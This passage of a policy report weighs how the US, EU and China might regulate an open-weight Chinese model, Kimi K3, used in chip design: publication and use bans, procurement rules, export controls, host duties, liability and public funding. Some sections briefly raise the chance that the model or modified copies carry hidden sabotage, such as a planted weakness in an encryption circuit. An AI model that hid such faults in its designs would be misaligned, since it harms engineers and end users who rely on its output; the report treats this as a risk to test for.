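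The law could prohibit publishing weights, hosting them, downloading them or owning a copy. A ban on publishing would affect a few developers, while a ban on ownership would put every university with K3 on its servers in breach of the law. Legislators would also have to define the banned model. If they listed K3's exact files, the ban would not cover fine-tuned or compressed versions, which have different files but much the same abilities. A ban on every model above a certain size would miss smaller models that later matched K3's abilities.

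MacCarthy opposes a general ban on open models but would ban those that fail a safety assessment. The usual objection is that a banned model would spread around the world within minutes, so only law-abiding Americans would lose it. MacCarthy replies that people need somewhere to download the weights and computers to run them on, and that an American ban could apply to Hugging Face and the big cloud companies. The model would remain available in obscure places, but most people and companies would avoid it.

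A ban on publishing weights would stop most casual misuse, because few individuals could run K3 without a hosting company. But a state design bureau could copy the files from a server abroad and run them on its own machines, while an American laboratory with a confidential PDK would obey the law and lose a tool that it can't easily replace with a cloud model. In engineering, a ban would therefore restrict many users who pose little danger and do little to stop the organisations most able to build weapons. It could still be worthwhile for a model that let individuals cause mass casualties, because stopping most of them would save lives even if a few states kept copies.

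An agreement with China could achieve much more, since the Chinese government can prevent publication. MacCarthy proposes starting with narrow, technical dangers that both governments want to avoid, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Chip design would be a poor subject because the two countries are competing in it.

If the United States banned open weights and persuaded its allies to do the same, those allies would depend more on American closed models, which the US government could cut off as it did Fable in June. An ally that refused could keep using Chinese open-weight models.

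The broadest proposal in the US Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. The bill, which Congress has not passed, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause the development of advanced AI, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026).

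Such a law would apply to closed models as well as published ones. American companies could no longer develop advanced models to publish. If K3 had one of the precursor traits, American hosts might have to stop offering it, and companies with private copies would need to know whether they could still legally run them. Moonshot could continue its work in Beijing unless China passed a similar law. Anyone outside the United States who had already downloaded K3 could keep using it to design chips.

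## Measures that apply after publication

A ban on publication would come too late for Kimi K3, but governments can still regulate the people who use, host, modify and sell it. Each measure would affect only some of the four users compared earlier. Most would restrict the start-up that rents accelerators more than the other users, and hardly any would affect the state design bureau.

### What governments buy and use

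The first restrictions on Chinese models applied to apps. In 2025 a German regulator asked Apple and Google to remove DeepSeek's app, Italy stopped the company from processing Italians' data, and Australia and several US agencies barred the app from official devices. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, points out that all these measures respond to the app sending what people type to servers in China. That concern does not arise when a laboratory runs a copy of K3 on its own server, because the copy sends no data elsewhere.

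Congress is considering bans on the models themselves. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) describes two proposals. One is the China FIREWALL Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced on 1 October. It would stop federal agencies from using or buying AI models from "foreign entities of concern". Agencies would also have to remove these models from existing systems and could not buy software that relies on them. The bill makes exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research.

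The other proposal is section 1651 of the Senate's annual defence bill. It names ten companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), and would bar the Department of Defense from buying, deploying or using their models. The ban would also cover "derivative models", meaning models substantially derived from a restricted model by fine-tuning, compression, merging or distillation. Neither proposal had become law by mid-October.

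Micius-Flash is clearly a derivative model, because its developers started from Alibaba's Qwen. Distillation is harder to judge. NVIDIA's latest Nemotron models are largely distilled from Chinese models, and Palantir has announced a system for running Nemotron in US agencies. Depending on how officials interpret "substantially", the ban could cover one of the main American alternatives. A contractor would also struggle to prove the origin of a model like Cadence's Maestro, whose developer won't say what it started from.

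Both proposals, as Zhou describes them, cover models and software, so a company could apparently still design a chip with K3 and sell the chip to the government. This gap is strange if lawmakers fear that K3 might hide a weakness in an encryption circuit, because a flaw in a chip is much harder to fix than one in a program. Independent checks of the finished circuit would deal with this risk better, whichever model designed it.

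The start-up would lose the most from a procurement ban if it hoped to sell software to the government. The laboratory might have to stop using K3 on projects for the Pentagon, depending on its contracts. The student and the foreign bureau could carry on as before.

### The Entity List

The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organisations that American companies can't supply without a licence. Commerce considered adding several Chinese AI developers in 2025, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that a panel from several departments approved listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. By June 2026 Commerce had added no organisations to the list for eight months,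 the longest gap in over a decade, according to 齐's *美国政府暂缓拉黑DeepSeek、长鑫存储等百余家中企* (2026).

K3 revived the debate in July. Just Security lists other options that officials discussed, including a national emergency declaration, disclosure rules, and warning letters from intelligence agencies and financial regulators. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites a New York Times report that the White House preferred banning specific models to a blanket ban. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) quotes a public statement in which officials objected mainly to "large-scale, covert industrial distillation".

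By mid-October the government had not listed any of these developers over distillation. Zhou adds that Trump's adviser David Sacks had suggested the American companies' own defences made government action less urgent. The most important federal move since then has been the November rule on renting advanced chips.

In law, listing a company restricts what Americans send to it, not what they receive from it. If Commerce listed Moonshot, a laboratory in Arizona could therefore keep running K3, although the source quoted by Axios said that a listing would effectively cut off American access to the developers' models. The laboratory would need a licence to send Moonshot unpublished code, such as a private improvement to the software that runs the model, but posting the code publicly would generally take it outside the rules.

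Listing a company does little to stop others from using the weights it publishes, as the case of Z.ai shows. The Commerce Department listed the company, then called Zhipu AI, in January 2025. A year and a half later, the American company Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to investigate the attack on its systems, and CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, downloaded the same model to test it. A listing might still lead cautious companies to drop a model, since few managers want to explain to a customer why the list doesn't apply.

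Other legal tools go further:

| US measure | What it restricts | Effect on an American who already has K3's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Supplying Moonshot | Can keep using K3 |
| Ban on sales and updates | Moonshot's business in the United States | Depends on the order; may lose official updates |
| Economic sanctions | Payments and contracts with Moonshot | Unclear |
| Ban on using K3 | Running the model | Has to stop |

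The Commerce Department used the second tool against the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky in 2024. Americans could legally keep the copies they had installed, but the company had to stop updating them, and antivirus software that isn't updated soon misses new viruses. K3, by contrast, would work as well as before without updates.

Sanctions would probably rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president restrict dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency. They could stop Amazon from signing the hosting agreement that K3's licence requires of large companies. A laboratory can use K3 without paying Moonshot or signing an agreement, so sanctions would have fewer dealings to block. The act also exempts "informational materials", and in 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exemption to block restrictions on TikTok. Whether model weights qualify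 is an open question.

A ban on use would stop the student, the laboratory and the start-up if they are American and obey the law. The bureau is outside American jurisdiction and would ignore it. Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* argues that a ban would mainly hurt American start-ups and other companies that have built on open models. This is a good argument against banning K3, but it would be weaker if tests had shown that a model contained deliberate sabotage. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* proposes gathering that kind of evidence before deciding.

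### Duties for companies that host models

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The reporting duty wouldn't have applied to running K3, because that isn't training, but a foreign start-up renting servers would have had its identity checked. The November 2026 rule creates a similar duty indirectly, because the operator of a data centre that may exceed the limit on computing for Chinese companies needs to know where its customers are based.

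A duty to check customers' identities that is aimed at chip design would also have to cover model hosts, since they serve people who can't rent 32 accelerators. Checking every customer would be expensive and would deter many harmless users. Small chip projects would be missed if hosts checked only large accounts. With a threshold of $10,000 in monthly spending and the earlier estimate of $200 a run, a customer could complete about 50 runs like K3's 48-hour chip project in a month before being checked.

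Identity checks would help investigators find a customer after something had gone wrong, but would not show a host what a circuit was for. The student and the start-up would have to identify themselves, though either could move to a host in a country without the rule. The laboratory and the bureau run K3 on their own machines, so no host would check them.

Axios reports that the White House also considered allowing American companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability. A host can secure its servers and test K3 thoroughly, but it can't prove that the model's 2.8 trillion parameters contain no hidden behaviour. Most hosts would probably drop the model rather than give that guarantee, so the rule would work as a ban on hosting.

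### Who pays for a faulty design

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by a defective product, even if the manufacturer was careful. If a start-up uses K3 to design a battery charger, sells it in Germany, and the charger starts a kitchen fire, the victim has to prove that the charger was defective and caused the damage. The start-up can't avoid paying by showing that K3 designed the circuit.

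The directive also counts software as a product. A company that substantially modifies someone else's product and then sells it can become liable as the manufacturer, which is a serious risk for a firm selling a fine-tuned K3 for circuit design. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside commercial activity. A hobbyist who shares an altered model for free would have a good claim to that exemption. Moonshot's claim is weaker, because it publishes weights partly to attract paying customers and K3's licence restricts large hosts.

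China's Supreme People's Court has taken a gentler approach, requiring proof of fault before the provider of generative AI software has to pay for harm (Yablonskaya, 2026, *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*). The official commentary adds that the more autonomously a system acts, the more care its developer and provider owe relative to its users. The standard is stricter for physical AI, such as robots. A Chinese court could therefore expect a good deal of care from the supplier of an agent that designs a chip for 48 hours without help.

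Putting most of the liability on whoever sells the finished product seems right for engineering. The start-up knows what the charger has to withstand, which Moonshot does not, and it can pay for tests on real boards and decide not to sell the charger. But if developers were never liable, they would have less reason to test for faults that affect every user. A reasonable compromise would be to hold developers liable for careless testing or for concealing a known fault, and to leave ordinary design errors to the manufacturer.

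Liability gives the start-up a strong reason to check its designs, if it has enough money or insurance to be worth suing. It matters less to the student and the laboratory, because they mostly make prototypes. A state bureau designing weapons has little to fear from a civil court abroad.

### Reporting faults and following modified versions

Incident-reporting rules mostly apply to developers. California's SB 53, for example, requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law covers only models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which K3 probably didn't reach. Even if K3 were covered, a converter that gives wrong readings would not count as a critical safety incident. Moonshot also can't report what happens on private copies.

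Engineering would benefit more from a system for users to report faults. American aviation has had one since 1976, when NASA began collecting confidential reports from pilots and others about errors and near misses. A similar service for AI-assisted design could have warned other designers about the wiring error that made Yoshioka's converter appear to pass. Chip companies would need confidentiality too, because a useful report might reveal details of a factory's process. The student, the laboratory and the start-up could all use the warnings, and so could the bureau if the service published them.

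In September, the United States and China set up a dialogue and a channel for communicating about advanced AI incidents, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Beijing has more influence over Moonshot than Washington does, so the channel could help if American testers found a serious fault in a Chinese model.

Governments can also watch public repositories for modified versions of K3. An institute could test the most popular ones each month, warn users about versions with hidden faults, and ask the repository to remove them. This would protect students and start-ups from sabotage at modest cost. It would not detect versions that people modify in private, including any the bureau makes.

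### Preparing for what open models will do

Preparation means using the months before open-weight models match the best closed ones to strengthen whatever the open-weight models could threaten. It is the most promising response to the bureau because it doesn't depend on identifying the user or getting their cooperation. Özcan and colleagues recommend public investment in such preparation alongside technical safeguards.

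In computer security, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected institutions early access to Claude Mythos so that they could find weaknesses in their own systems. Institutions in about 15 countries eventually took part, according to Fortune (2026). No comparable programme for hardware design seems to be publicly known.

An early-access programme for chips could let makers of encryption chips and car electronics use the best closed models to look for weaknesses and hidden circuits in existing designs. A defence ministry could have a model design the guidance electronics that a militia might build from ordinary parts, then test its own jammers against them. The ministry could do this without knowing which militia might build them or which model that militia would use.

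Hardware is difficult to fix in time because it takes so long to change. Suppose someone uses a closed model to find a way to extract the secret keys from a widely used chip, and open-weight models can do the same six months later. If engineers need two months to redesign the chip and five to get it back from a shared manufacturing run, the first corrected chips arrive in month seven. By then attackers have had the ability for a month, and all the chips already in use still have to be replaced. Software and FPGAs are much easier to fix, since their owners may be able to install a correction within days.

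Manufacturers would therefore have to start work before anyone had demonstrated the danger, and might spend money on threats that never arrive. Some of the work would be useful anyway, because better simulation tools and independent checks also catch the ordinary mistakes that K3 and human engineers make.

Chip controls can give defenders more time. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to become 12 or more if it loses all access to computing abroad. Everyone who relies on Moonshot's models would also have to wait longer for the next one.

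### Depending on the next release

The laboratory can keep using K3 as long as it has servers to run it. But its competitors will move on to better models, and the laboratory will want a successor it can run privately. Getting one will depend on a company in Beijing and two governments.

China's Ministry of Commerce proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October. According to AsiaOne, the controls would cover the overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology, with simpler licensing for open-source exports. They would exempt technology that is already public, so they would not affect existing copies of K3. They would also exempt access through apps and APIs.

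Under that last exemption, Beijing would let foreigners send prompts to a Chinese server more freely than it would let them download a new model's weights. The student could go on using an API, but the laboratory, which needs the weights because its factory's files can't leave the building, could lose access to the best new models.

The ministry had already met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July to discuss limiting foreigners' access to their most advanced models, with options as strict as barring public release, according to CNAS (2026). In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) expect a three-level system in which companies would publish basic models freely, submit frontier models to a security review, and keep the most sensitive ones inside China.

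CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* argues that the October draft signalled a potential shift in China's long-standing support for open-weight models, and examines the consequences for AI sovereignty. The Straits Times column *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that Beijing isn't stopping the flow of open models now but is making clear that it can, and that start-ups and research institutions abroad could suffer more than the Chinese companies.

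Chinese companies have so far continued to release their models abroad. Chinese state media reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had clearance to do so (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*), and Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights less than three weeks after the draft appeared. Cheung and Wang explain that Beijing supports open weights partly to make up for a shortage of computing power. If so, that support may weaken once Chinese companies catch up.

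Governments that build national AI systems have the same problem on a larger scale. Chavez (2026), in *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, analysed 50 government-backed language-model projects outside the United States and China, using data collected by CNAS up to January 2026. At least 23 build on somebody else's open-weight model. These projects disclosed 36 uses of such models, and five families account for 35 of them:

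| Model family | Developer | Uses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | Meta | 14 |
| Mistral and Mixtral | Mistral | 7 |
| Gemma | Google | 6 |
| Qwen | Alibaba | 5 |
| Whisper | OpenAI | 3 |

The figures are from before K3's release and mostly concern national languages, so they are weak evidence of which models engineers use. But they show how much depends on a few companies. Chavez reports that Meta's AI chief considered Muse Spark unsuitable for open release in its current form, and that Alibaba was signalling a more closed approach. Meta has since said it will publish a later version, Muse Spark 1.2. A five-year national project therefore has to plan for the possibility that companies change their release policies within a year.

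The cheapest precaution is to store verified copies of today's models. K3's licence allows copying, so a national library could keep the model for researchers in case the usual download sites have to remove it. Engineering teams can also keep their test cases and tool scripts independent of any one model, as in Yoshioka's agent set-up, so that switching models takes days rather than months.

### Public money for open models

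The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) warns that Europe would replace one dependency with another if it adopted Chinese open-weight models uncritically. The alternative is to fund models developed in Europe. Chavez lists several European projects that train models from scratch, including Switzerland's Apertus, Spain's ALIA, Germany's SOOFI and the EU's OpenEuroLLM. Apertus comes with its training data, so an engineer could check whether a circuit it produced was copied from an example in that data. K3's users can't do this.

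The budgets are small. OpenEuroLLM has €37.4 million, and the German government put €20 million into SOOFI. In the United States, the National Science Foundation and NVIDIA committed $152 million in 2025, about half of it from the foundation, to open models for science built by the Allen Institute for AI. According to Zhou, NVIDIA alone has invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, an American start-up that develops open-weight models.

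Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the government should make safer American open-weight models a national priority. Funding these models would help, and so would buying them. Under the Palantir and NVIDIA arrangement, agencies that adapt Nemotron keep the resulting weights, so they wouldn't lose that work if they changed supplier.

Domestic models could already suit some laboratories better than K3. Reflection AI released its first model, Beam, in October. At 4 bits each, Beam's 501 billion parameters would take up about 250 gigabytes and fit on one server with eight H100s, whereas K3 needs four such servers. Reflection built Beam for software engineering and agents, and its ability to design circuits has not yet been tested.

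Public money would probably achieve more if spent on specialised models than on another attempt to match the frontier. Micius-Flash, a small model, already matches some much larger ones on hardware code. A public project could train an American or European model in the same way, using the open SKY130 and GF180MCU kits, then publish the training examples and tests. Students and small laboratories would gain the most, because they could run the model on one graphics card.

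The state bureau could also download an engineering model that a government has paid for. The government should therefore test how much the model would help with weapons design before publishing it, as it would want Moonshot to do.
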